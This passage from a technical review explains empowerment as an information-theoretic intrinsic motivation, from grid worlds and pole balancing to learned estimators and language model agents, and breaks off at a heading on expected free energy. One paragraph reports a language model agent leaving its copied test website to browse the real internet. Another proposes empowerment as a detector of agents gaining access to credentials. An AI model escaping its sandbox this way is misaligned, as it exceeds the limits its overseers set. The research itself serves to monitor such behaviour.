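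In each round, the algorithm estimates empowerment as the average of the divergences, $\sum_a p_k(a)\, d_k(a)$. It stops when this estimate barely changes between rounds. Every action needs a starting probability above zero, because multiplication cannot raise a probability of zero.

The first example is the dry corner, where each action starts with a probability of 20%. The agent then stays in place 60% of the time and makes each of the two possible moves 20% of the time. The divergence is 0.74 bits for each of the three actions that keep it in place and 2.32 bits for each real move. Step 3 multiplies the probabilities by 1.67 and 5 respectively. After division by the total, each real move has a probability of one third, and the other three actions share the remaining third. One round of adjustment is always enough when each action has only one possible result, and here it makes all three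 results equally likely, so the next estimate is the correct 1.58 bits.

On the slippery floor, the same starting point gives an estimate of 0.78 bit. After one round, the three redundant actions have a combined probability of 43% and the estimate rises to 0.89 bit. After a second round, the values are 37% and 0.90 bit, and they settle at about 34% and 0.91 bit. Slipping therefore reduces the agent's empowerment by 0.67 bit in the corner and 0.95 bit on open floor, but empowerment is still higher on open floor.

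Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment in a noisy grid version of a standard test problem. In this problem, a taxi picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. Central cells scored higher than corners, as expected. The score also rose around the cell where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was in the taxi, around the destination, because the taxi could do something there that it could not do elsewhere. These cells are the subgoals of the usual delivery task, although the calculation included no reward for delivering the passenger.

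### Balancing a pole

In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues applied empowerment to a standard problem from control engineering. A cart runs along a track with a metre-long pole hinged to its top, and a controller has to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right. Their agent had the equations of motion, two possible actions (a force of 10 newtons to the left or to the right) and the rule of seeking high empowerment. It did not have the explicit goal of keeping the pole upright, which an engineer would usually include.

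The horizon was ten actions, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences. After each sequence, the agent's sensor recorded the pole's angle in one of 101 equal bins, ranging from flat on one side to flat on the other. The system is very sensitive to small differences, so the researchers ran every sequence from 625 starting points clustered around the state they wanted to score. They then calculated the capacity with Blahut's algorithm.

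Jung and colleagues point out that in a continuous world without noise, every action may have a distinct result, in which case empowerment is always at its maximum. The bins prevent this by limiting the sensor's resolution, and some noise in the movement would also prevent it.

For a pole that started at rest, empowerment was highest at the vertical. Beyond a critical angle it dropped abruptly to zero, since the pole would fall whatever the agent did. The greedy controller predicted the state each of the two pushes would lead to, calculated the ten-step empowerment of each state and chose the push that led to the higher value. When Klyubin and colleagues ran the system under this rule, it balanced the pole. The controller looked eleven steps ahead in all and had no overall plan for keeping the pole up.

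A pole that leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical has slightly higher empowerment than an upright one, by up to 0.07 bit, or about 5% more distinguishable results. An experimenter can start the pole in such a state, but the agent cannot reach it by its own pushes in a continuous run. The off-centre peaks in empowerment also disappear if there is no cart and the agent turns the pole directly at its base. Upright is therefore the highest-empowerment state that the agent can both reach and maintain, which is why it balances the pole.

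This is stronger evidence than the grid examples, because the behaviour is difficult and nothing in the rule refers to it. The result also depends on the cart being too weak to raise a fallen pole, so that a fall removes all of the agent's control over the angle. If the agent could easily lift the pole again, it would lose much less control when the pole fell. The experiment shows that empowerment can lead an agent to protect a condition on which its control depends. It does not show that control depends on every condition an engineer might want, and Klyubin and colleagues give the counterexample of a task in which the pole has to fall to the right.

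### Evolving a sensor and detecting a book

An agent can also raise its empowerment by changing its body. In the same paper, the researchers simulated the evolution of a sensor for an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre. The sensor had up to 20 detectors in fixed positions around the agent, and it reported only which of them received the strongest signal. A sensor's fitness was the four-step empowerment it gave the agent, minus a small penalty for each detector.

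When the agent started within 11 cells of the source, the best detectors formed a cluster that told the agent roughly where it was relative to the source. When it started 12 or more cells away, they formed an arc that gave only the direction of the source. Nobody had specified either design. In a companion experiment that evolved the agent's movements for a fixed sensor, many different designs did equally well. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent can choose its actions freely but has to take information from the environment in whatever form it comes.

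However, empowerment does not distinguish between useful and useless control. Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that, under this kind of selection, an animal in total darkness would lose its eyes if they took resources to maintain, but would keep them if it could produce a flash of light and see it, even if the flash served no other purpose.

The 2008 paper also includes an experiment with a real robot dog, a Sony AIBO. The robot lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, while an infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. After every 200 actions, the researchers put a book in front of the robot for 100 actions. With the book there, the same tilt produced a different reading, so an agent that knew about the book would have more empowerment than one that did not.

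The robot had no direct signal that the book was there. Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to search for a simple two-state memory, updated from the last action and sensor reading, that would increase the robot's empowerment as much as possible. Where knowing about the book made a significant difference, the search tended to find a memory that achieved most of the gain, and its two states matched the presence and absence of the book. They describe this as a rudimentary kind of meaning. The result shows that empowerment can help an agent pick out a relevant feature of its surroundings from its own data, though the book was the only thing that changed in this setting.

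### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

In the maze and on the cart, the agent could improve only its own position. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) placed an agent in a world of blocks modelled on the computer game *Minecraft*. Its twelve actions included moving, picking up a block, putting it down and destroying it. The agent knew exactly how the world worked, but its score counted only the different locations it could reach in 15 steps.

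Twelve actions over 15 steps give more than $10^{16}$ sequences, too many to check. The agent instead tried 1,000 random sequences from each state and counted the locations where they ended. If a random sequence reaches a location with probability $p$, a sample of $m$ sequences will include it with probability $1 - (1-p)^m$. A location that one sequence in a thousand reaches therefore has a 63% chance of being counted. Missed locations make the estimate too low, and sampling favours states from which many routes lead to the same places. Sampling also adds some randomness to the agent's choices, which can help it leave a position where every neighbouring state is slightly worse.

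The researchers compared three bodies under the same rule. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent had no use for blocks and cleared them from the middle of its world. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of any hole it dug. Its score still included the locations it could have reached by digging, because the score covers everything an agent could do, including options that would destroy most of the others.

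To check that the agents had adapted the world to themselves, the researchers calculated how much empowerment each kind of body would have in a world that another kind had rebuilt. The climbing agent's finished world gave a flying agent less empowerment, and vice versa. An observer could work out from the arrangement of the blocks how the builder moved.

Another version of the world contained lava, which killed the agent on contact. When a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the land, it usually fetched a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. Each step raised its score, so the greedy rule was enough. When lava spread across the whole surface, the agent built an island, dug a cave and sealed the roof, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. It did not die in any of about 50 trials.

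Salge and colleagues accept that a reinforcement learner with a large penalty for touching lava would also have learned to avoid it, and that a real animal would be more likely to respond to pain. They argue for empowerment on the grounds that one rule produced the staircases, the bridge and the cave, where a designer would otherwise have had to write a reward for each. The comparison is fair with respect to rewards, but the agent also had a perfect model of its world, which an animal or a robot would have to learn.

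### Can vital quantities come from options?

In the pole experiment, the agent corrected each departure from the vertical much as a body corrects its temperature, although nobody had given it a set point. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that homeostatic variables could arise in a similar way in evolution. To survive, an organism must be able to counteract disturbances. Selection would favour organisms that maintained conditions in which their actions still had an effect, and over many generations this tendency could become specific drives such as hunger, pain avoidance and temperature regulation.

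If this is right, empowerment explains why an organism regulates the quantities it does, whereas homeostatic theories take those quantities as given. An animal would regulate its temperature because a body that is too cold can do very little. But the explanation works only if the loss of control falls within the agent's planning horizon. A pole falls in a fraction of a second, but an animal that misses a meal can be almost as capable an hour later. An empowerment maximiser with a short horizon would therefore not become hungry in time, so a separate drive that acts earlier would still be an advantage. Klyubin and colleagues suggest how such drives could develop, but they do not simulate the process.

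They think it unlikely that organisms measure their empowerment and maximise it, which would be the strong version of their principle. The weak version is that evolution has produced organisms whose behaviour and bodies come close to maximising empowerment. Salge and colleagues add a separate hypothesis about bodies, that adaptation tends to increase an organism's empowerment over the generations. To test this, they propose evolving simulated agents for some other purpose and then checking whether their empowerment has increased. The sensor experiment cannot serve as this test because it used empowerment as the measure of fitness.

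The weak version is difficult to refute because a researcher can choose the horizon after seeing the behaviour. Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable of their model, and give the example of a predator chasing prey. The chase uses energy and time, so over a short horizon it lowers the predator's empowerment and the predator should not chase, but over a long horizon it raises empowerment because a predator that has eaten will live longer and be able to do more. They conclude that the principle also covers the pursuit of specific targets if the horizon is long enough.

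However, a horizon long enough to justify the hunt may also be long enough to remove the differences between many other states, as in the maze where every cell scored the same. Long horizons also require a lot of computation. With only five actions, there are nearly 10 million sequences of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. Salge and colleagues describe one shortcut, which is to keep the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and build longer ones from their endpoints. Later researchers have trained neural networks to estimate empowerment without listing the sequences.

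## Empowerment in learning machines

The agents in the last section had exact models of small worlds. A robot with a camera has no such model, and even with one the calculation would grow too quickly to be useful. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) gives the computational complexity of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm as order $N^K S^2$ for an agent with $N$ actions, a horizon of $K$ steps and $S$ possible states. If the states are black-and-white images of only 20 by 20 pixels, $S$ can be as large as $2^{400}$. Each state also has its own best distribution over action sequences, so the agent has to repeat the maximisation for every state it might enter.

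Assuming that the agent picks every sequence equally often would take less computation, but it can miss most of the agent's control. In an example from Jung and colleagues, 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the hundredth leads to another. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit, but the mutual information is only about 0.08 bit if it picks every action equally often.

Jung and colleagues kept the maximisation and extended it to continuous states. They estimated the divergences in the algorithm from random samples of the results of each action sequence. Their agent learned a model of the world using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. It chained one-step predictions to predict three or five steps ahead. In standard control problems such as balancing a pole, the agent moved to or near the states that engineers usually set as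 goals. But the number of comparisons in each round still grew with the square of the number of sequences. Five actions over five steps give 3,125 sequences and almost 10 million comparisons for every random sample.

### Guessing the action from its result

Mohamed and Rezende's method needs neither a list of sequences nor a model of the world. Because mutual information is symmetric, one can calculate how much the final state $S'$ reveals about the action sequence $A$ that led to it:

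$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

The agent chooses its own actions, so it can calculate $H(A \mid s)$. The other entropy depends on $p(a \mid s, s')$, the probability that sequence $a$ was the one that led from $s$ to $s'$, which the agent does not know. Mohamed and Rezende train a neural network, the decoder, to guess it. Let $q(a \mid s, s')$ be the decoder's guess. A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so on average $\log p(a \mid s,s')$ is at least as large as $\log q(a \mid s,s')$, and therefore

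$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a \mid s, s')\big]$$

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, and improving $q$ tightens it. The gap is the average divergence of $p$ from $q$, so it is zero when the decoder's probabilities are correct.

In the faulty box, the light matches the button nine times in ten and the capacity is 0.53 bit. A decoder that assigns 90% probability to the matching button gives an estimate exactly equal to the capacity. Assigning 70% lowers the estimate to 0.36 bit, and assigning 99% lowers it to 0.32. A probability that is too low or too high therefore reduces the estimate, and no decoder can raise it above the true value.

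Belikov explains why it is easier to infer an action from the cells before and after it than to predict the next cell. An agent in the middle of a grid can reach four neighbouring cells, so a network that predicts the next cell has to represent four possibilities. If the network is given both cells, only one action explains the move.

The decoder only measures the information that a given way of choosing sequences achieves. To approach the maximum, the method also adjusts the choice. It repeatedly trains the decoder on recent experience and then shifts probability towards the sequences that the decoder can identify. For a fixed decoder, and leaving out a constant that limits the randomness of the choice, the best weight for a sequence is

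$$w(a) = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\ln q(a \mid s,s')]\big)$$

and the estimate of empowerment is the logarithm of the sum of the weights. In the dry corner of the last section, three actions leave the agent where it is, so a perfect decoder gives each a probability of one third. The two real moves have a weight of 1 each. The weights add up to 3, and $\log_2 3$ is the 1.58 bits found before. In larger worlds another network learns to output the estimate for any state directly, so the agent does not have to repeat the maximisation.

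Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates of empowerment with exact calculations in rooms of up to 400 states, with a horizon of five steps. Their networks received only images of 20 by 20 pixels. The estimated and exact maps matched, with peaks in the centre of a large room and near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values.

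They then used the method in worlds too large for an exact check. An agent in a maze walled itself off from flowing lava. In a simulation with realistic physics, another agent fled from a predator that would have moved it to a random place. When a locked door separated two rooms, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, then near the door. Working from pixels, these agents behaved much as earlier ones had with a perfect model, but their worlds were still small.

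### Skills that react to the world

This method still scores fixed, open-loop sequences of actions. Salge and colleagues had expected feedback to make little difference in most settings, but *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid world where it makes a large difference. An agent in the open centre of this grid risks being sent back to a starting point if it acts blindly, and the risk grows with the length of the sequence. Open-loop empowerment there therefore falls quickly as sequences get longer, and it is highest in a narrow corridor in one corner. An agent that chooses each action after seeing where it is can steer through the centre reliably, so its empowerment there grows with the length of the behaviour. (Gregor and colleagues describe the growth as quadratic. On a grid this can apply only to the number of reachable cells, since empowerment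 in bits is at most the logarithm of that number.) An agent that maximised open-loop empowerment would therefore go to the corridor, which is one of the places where it can do least.

Their solution was to replace the action sequence with a code $z$ that selects a whole policy. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ can react to events, and the agent keeps the same code until the behaviour ends. Each such behaviour is a skill. The agent tries to make the final state reveal which code it used, so its reward is

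$$r = \log q(z \mid s_0, s') - \log p(z \mid s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the state in which the skill began, $q$ is a network that guesses the code and $p(z \mid s_0)$ is the probability of choosing that code there.

Training proved unstable. *Variational Intrinsic Control* reported that agents with neural networks do not explore as the theory predicts. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) attributes this to the reward, which represents empowerment only once the networks used to compute it have converged. Before then, an agent that tries something new may earn a low reward because the network cannot yet recognise the behaviour.

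A fixed list of skills also limits how much information the choice of skill can carry, with eight skills carrying at most 3 bits. Gregor and colleagues proposed another version without a preset number of skills, but *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) showed that its reward is biased in environments with random events, so training can settle on a worse solution.

### Small pushes with large effects

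Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, returned to open-loop sequences and simplified the channel instead. They assumed that the final state is a matrix $G(s)$ times the action sequence, plus noise. Linear algebra splits such a matrix into independent directions, and in each direction the agent's pushes have a certain gain $\rho_i$. If the agent has a total power $P$ to spend and spends $\sigma_i$ in direction $i$, its empowerment is

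$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{\sigma_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i \sigma_i = P}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\big(1 + \rho_i(s)\,\sigma_i\big)$$

Suppose there are two directions, with gains of 4 and 1, and the total power is 1. The best division puts 0.875 into the strong direction and 0.125 into the weak one, which gives 1.17 bits. With half the power, all of it should go into the strong direction, which gives 0.79 bits. A short search finds the best division without enumerating action sequences.

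Most environments are not linear, so Zhao and colleagues train neural networks to encode states and action sequences in a form that makes the relation between them linear. They call the method Latent-GCE (latent Gaussian channel empowerment) and use its estimate of empowerment as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learner.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, used the same formula to explain why agents that maximise empowerment balance poles. For an agent that can push only weakly, the gains depend on how sensitive later states are to earlier actions. A push at step $r$ changes the next state, and the dynamics then amplify or damp that change at every later step. When a pendulum is upright, a tiny push decides which way it falls and the difference grows rapidly, so empowerment is higher there than at the bottom, where the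 same push causes only a small wobble. Lyapunov exponents measure how fast small differences grow in the long run, and the paper shows that a version of empowerment reduces to these exponents, restricted to the directions in which the agent can push.

In simulations, the pendulum started hanging down, and the motor was too weak to lift it directly. The agent knew the equations of motion and had a horizon of half a second. By always moving towards higher empowerment, it swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds until it reached the top, then held it there with very small pushes. The same rule raised a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. This is a stronger result than the earlier one with the cart, where the pole started near the top and the agent only had to keep it from falling.

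The explanation applies only to weak agents, since a strong motor could force the pendulum into any position. It also depends on noise in the sensor, because amplification helps only against noise that does not grow with the agent's pushes. Random disturbances that enter together with the pushes grow at the same rate.

### Potential and effective empowerment

Once an agent has to learn its skills, the control that it could have and the control that it has achieved so far can differ greatly. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, separate the two quantities. Let $Z$ be the code that selects a skill and $S_+$ a randomly chosen later state, with nearer states more likely. The effective empowerment of a set of skills $\pi$ in state $s$ is the mutual information they achieve, and potential empowerment is the largest value that any set of skills could achieve there:

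$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s) = I^{\pi}(Z; S_+ \mid s), \qquad \mathfrak{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathfrak{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s)$$

Potential empowerment is the same quantity as before, but defined over reactive skills instead of fixed action sequences. Training cannot increase this maximum in a given state. Belikov notes that an agent can only learn to get closer to it or to move to states where it is higher.

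Skill-discovery methods do only the first. A well-known example is DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2019. DIAYN draws a random code at the start of each episode, and a classifier predicts the code from the states the agent visits. The agent earns more reward when the prediction is correct, so its skills become easy to tell apart. This increases the mutual information between skills and states, a form of effective empowerment.

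Suppose such an agent always starts in the corner of the empty five-by-five room and each skill lasts two steps. It can learn at most six skills, one for each cell within reach, for an effective empowerment of 2.58 bits. If it first walked to the middle, it could learn 13 skills, for 3.70 bits. The reward doesn't encourage walking to the middle, because it depends on how distinct the skills are and not on how much the agent can do after they end. A skill that ends in a pit would earn full reward as long as no other skill ended there.

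*Intrinsically motivated option learning* makes a related criticism of the fixed, uniform distribution over codes that DIAYN and similar methods use. The fixed distribution has made training more reliable, but the choice of skill no longer depends on the agent's state.

Rewarding effective empowerment can still help an agent explore in some tasks. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, trained two networks to predict an agent's next sensor reading and gave only one of them the agent's action. The agent earned an extra reward when knowing the action improved the prediction. In a world of three connected rooms with a reward in the last, it needed about 670,000 steps on average to master the task, compared with 6.7 million for an agent without the extra reward and 330,000 for one rewarded for novelty.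 The empowerment-inspired agent was the fastest in a second world, where it had to fetch a key, and the differences in a third were not significant.

### Two policies in one agent

Ji and colleagues use skill discovery to estimate empowerment. Their method, SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), trains a skill policy to carry out skills and a potential policy to move to states where many skills are available. In each episode, the potential policy acts for the first 100 steps. The agent then draws a skill code at random and follows the skill policy for the rest of the episode. The potential policy is rewarded for the success of the skills that start from the state it reached.

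A classifier scores how well a later state $s_+$ identifies the code $z$ of a skill that began in $s_0$:

$$f(s_0, s_+, z) = \frac{1}{\tau}\, z^{\top}\big(\phi(s_+) - \phi(s_0)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a neural network that turns a state into a list of numbers, and $\tau$ is a constant. A skill scores well if it moves the state in the direction of its own code. The classifier learns by picking the true code out of a batch that also contains random ones. The reward for the skill policy is the score minus the logarithm of the average exponentiated score over random codes, which estimates $\log q(z \mid s_0,s_+)/p(z)$.

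Let $V(s_0, z)$ be the discounted sum of this reward that the agent expects when it starts skill $z$ in $s_0$, scaled by $1-\gamma$. By the same argument as for Mohamed and Rezende's decoder,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[V(s_0,z)\big] \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)$$

The first gap comes from an imperfect classifier and the second from imperfect skills. The potential policy's reward at each step is the average of $V$ over eight random codes. In practice, a network must also estimate $V$, and its errors can break the bound.

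The experiments used three continuous tasks and one game. In each, the researchers chose which variables counted towards empowerment:

| Task | Variables that counted | Potential policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: a four-legged body in an arena with a ball | All 42 variables of the state | Walked to the central area | Spread out across the arena |
| AntSoccer: the same body and ball | Position of the ball | Walked to the ball | Kicked and dribbled it in different directions |
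| BuilderBench: a gripper and three cubes | Positions of the cubes | Moved behind the cubes | Knocked them in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic: a survival game | Contents of the inventory | Gathered materials and made tools | Mined, built and crafted |

Ji and colleagues compared SEE with Mohamed and Rezende's method and with Latent-GCE on the continuous tasks only. Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable, and its agent barely moved in Ant and AntSoccer. The Latent-GCE agent stayed still in Ant. In AntSoccer it sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the agent could do less with it. Neither method has complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions, which might perform worse than the originals. These versions did reproduce the earlier finding that Latent-GCE identifies the upright pendulum as a high-empowerment state and Mohamed and Rezende's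 method does not.

The potential policy depended on the skills starting where it stopped. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes, the agent still learned skills from its starting point, but it no longer reliably reached the cubes or the centre of the arena.

### Tools, houses and survival

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. The player has 17 actions and sees only part of the world, encoded as 1,345 numbers. It has to eat, drink and sleep, and can gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, but the agent received no reward for them.

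After a billion training steps, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode. The best earlier method based on intrinsic motivation had reached about 5.5 after the same number of steps, a figure Ji and colleagues took from another paper. The comparison is not exact, because for every step counted, SEE used about 0.9 extra simulated steps to train its classifier. These extra steps involved copying the agent's situation in the simulator and trying other skills from there, which a robot in the real world could not do.

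In the first 100 steps of one episode, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From there, different skills led it to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace or kill an enemy. Estimated empowerment rose while the potential policy gathered materials and fell while the skills used them. Ji and colleagues describe this as accruing power and then spending it.

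Early in training, the agent also surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night, which the paper calls building a house. The paper shows selected episodes with similar structures from all five training runs, but does not report how often this happened.

The agent dodged and killed zombies and skeletons, as one would expect if death reduces empowerment to zero. For comparison, Ji and colleagues trained an agent that received one point for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. An agent rewarded only for survival has no reason to make a tool that does not help it live longer, whereas an agent that seeks empowerment gains from any tool that gives it more to do. Ji and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear which agent survived longer.

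### Which variables count

In Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the 12 numbers that describe the inventory, though the agent could see everything else and use it to choose its actions. They had to leave out health, hunger and thirst to get sensible behaviour, because an agent seeking control over its health would seek the ability to lower it as well as raise it. The formula does not distinguish between keeping a quantity in a safe range and being able to move it anywhere. This is awkward for the idea that an agent could come to regulate its vital quantities by keeping its options open.

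The choice also affects how to interpret the achievements. Many of the 22 involve collecting or making something that goes into the inventory, so an agent that seeks control over its inventory is likely to unlock them. The result shows that the method can learn long chains of actions without a reward for each, but it does not show that the agent would have learned the same chains by seeking empowerment over everything it sees.

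Another problem, mentioned earlier, is that every action may have a distinct result in a continuous world without noise. If the classifier can detect the difference, two skills that bend a joint by slightly different amounts can carry 1 bit, as much as two skills that take the ant to opposite ends of the arena. The mutual information can therefore be very large while almost nothing happens. Ji and colleagues added random noise to the states given to the classifier, which hides very small differences. They also judged success by outside measures such as the ant's distance from the ball.

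These precautions were necessary. With a more flexible formula for the classifier in Ant, the estimate of empowerment went up, but the agent explored less and stayed further from the centre.

Achievements did not track the empowerment estimates in Craftax-Classic either. The agent unlocked the most achievements, more than nine, when training left out the term that subtracts the scores of random codes, although without that term the value no longer estimates a lower bound on empowerment. The agent unlocked far fewer with the term in place throughout training, so the main experiments introduced it gradually. This suggests that some of the agent's success comes from how the training encourages exploration, not only from the quantity it is supposed to maximise.

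### Measuring language model agents

Effective empowerment can also serve as a measurement of an agent that is not trying to maximise it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied it to language models that act through text, for example by browsing a website. They measured the mutual information between the model's next action and a later state, given the current state, and averaged it over the states that the model visited:

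$$\mathfrak{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(A_t; S_* \mid s_t)\big]$$

Here $S_*$ is a state a random number of steps ahead. Networks learn to score how well a later observation fits the current one, with and without the action as an input. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate. The networks work on numerical summaries of the text, so two differently worded descriptions of the same situation can count as one state.

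The models had ordinary goals, such as reaching a square on a grid, but the estimator used neither the goals nor the rewards. In text versions of a grid world and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with exact values. They also rose and fell with the average reward. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bit in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bit in the Tower of Hanoi. Adding disks or boxes widened the gap between the control the models exerted and the maximum possible, which Song and colleagues calculated with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.

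They then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. In three of the four kinds of site, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward. In the fourth, a shopping site, the two were unrelated, perhaps because the models could move around the site easily but struggled to reason about prices. Across all the sites the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still higher than for simpler measures such as the variety of states visited.

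High empowerment scores sometimes came from behaviour that did not help with the task. In 40% of its attempts at Reddit tasks, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the copied site and browsed the real internet, which increased its estimated empowerment but not its success. In a customer-service test about retail orders, small models made up many invalid commands and scored higher than larger models because the commands produced a variety of error messages. Almost all attempts at the retail tasks failed, so there was little difference in ability for the measure to detect. In a similar test about airline bookings, where more attempts succeeded, empowerment increased with model size and ranked the models in the same order as their rewards.

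Song and colleagues also propose using the measure to detect when a model gains access to something important. They changed one website so that the model had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do its task. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bit on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09 bit. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative value is an error of the approximation. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which give no access on their own.

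## The free-energy principle and active inference

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues introduced the free-energy principle in 2006 as a theory of the brain and later extended it to anything that persists. It starts from the observation that a living thing occupies very few of the states its matter could be in. A person's temperature stays within a few degrees for decades, and a fish spends its whole life in water. This seems opposed to maximising empowerment, where an agent tries to keep many future states reachable.

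Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, ask what things must do if they exist, whereas most theories in biology explain what things must do in order to exist. They answer that anything that lasts has an attracting set, a set of characteristic states to which it keeps returning. Someone who watched it for long enough could record how often it makes each observation and so find $p(o)$, the probability of an observation for a thing of that kind.

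The surprise of an observation, $-\ln p(o)$, measures how improbable it is for a given species, not whether the animal feels surprised. In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) give the example of a fish on dry land. Being on land is extremely improbable for a fish, which will die unless it returns to water, but ordinary for a land animal. Since entropy is average surprise, an organism that keeps its surprise low over a lifetime stays within a small set of states. Corcoran and colleagues equate this with homeostasis.

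Friston and colleagues concede that their basic mathematics does not require a persisting thing to have low entropy, and that it applies to candle flames as well as people. To single out living things, they also assume that random fluctuations in an organism's own states are very small, so that it responds predictably to its surroundings.

### An upper bound on surprise

An organism cannot simply calculate its surprise. Its observations have hidden causes, and to find the probability of an observation it would have to add up the contributions of every possible cause:

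$$p(o) = \sum_s p(o \mid s)\, p(s)$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state of the world. The agent's generative model, $p(o,s) = p(o \mid s)\,p(s)$, describes how hidden states produce observations. In a realistic world, the sum over $s$ has far too many terms to compute.

The solution resembles the one that Mohamed and Rezende used for empowerment, where a network's guess replaced an unknown distribution. Let $q(s)$ be the agent's belief, which can be any probability distribution over hidden states that allows every possible cause. Multiply and divide each term of the sum by $q(s)$. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (a rule known as Jensen's inequality), so

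$$-\ln p(o) = -\ln \sum_s q(s)\, \frac{p(o,s)}{q(s)} \;\le\; \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)} = F$$

$F$ is the variational free energy. The agent can calculate it because it depends only on the agent's belief, its model and the observation. It is different from the free energy of thermodynamics, although the mathematics is similar. The literature uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

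The bound exceeds the surprise by a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s) \,\|\, p(s \mid o)\big) - \ln p(o)$$

The divergence is zero when the agent's belief equals $p(s \mid o)$, the correct belief according to Bayes' rule. The agent can therefore lower $F$ through perception, which improves the belief and tightens the bound without changing the surprise, or through action, which changes the observation and thus the surprise.

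For example, an animal might belong to a species that spends 80% of its time in a warm burrow and 20% outside. It feels cold 10% of the time in the burrow and 90% of the time outside, so the overall probability of feeling cold is 0.26 and the surprise of feeling cold is 1.35 nats. If the animal feels cold but keeps its usual belief that it is in the burrow with a probability of 80%, its free energy is 1.86 nats. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is outside is 69%. Adopting this belief lowers its free energy to 1.35 nats, and no other belief can lower it further. But if the animal crawls into the burrow and feels warm, its surprise falls to 0.30 nats.

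Another way to divide the same quantity becomes important later:

$$F = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(o \mid s)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s) \,\|\, p(s)\big)$$

The first term measures how badly the belief accounts for the observation. The second, called complexity, measures how far the agent has moved from its earlier belief. When the cold animal changes its belief, the first term falls from 1.86 to 0.78 nats and complexity rises from 0 to 0.57 nats. A change of belief lowers free energy only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases complexity.

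### A description and a theory of choice

The free-energy principle describes systems that persist. Friston and colleagues compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which a physicist can use to calculate a ball's path once the forces are known, but which is not an instruction for throwing the ball. They accept that the free-energy principle is unfalsifiable as a mathematical statement, which critics also hold against it. An experiment can, however, refute the particular generative model that a researcher proposes for an organism.

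Active inference is a theory of how an agent perceives and chooses, in which the agent starts with a poor belief and improves it, as the animal in the burrow did. But in the 2022 statement of the principle, Friston and colleagues *define* the belief as the correct distribution over external states, so the gap between free energy and surprise is zero from the start. They ask whether speaking of inference is then only "teleological window-dressing". They reply that the most likely path of such a system follows the same equations as a Bayesian filter, an algorithm that engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy data. This match justifies describing the path as inference, but it does not show that the system had to infer anything in order to persist. Corcoran and colleagues also leave open whether organisms carry out these computations or only behave as if they did.

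An agent that lowered only its present free energy would react only to cold it already feels. To choose between plans, it needs a score for observations it has not made yet.

### Expected free energy

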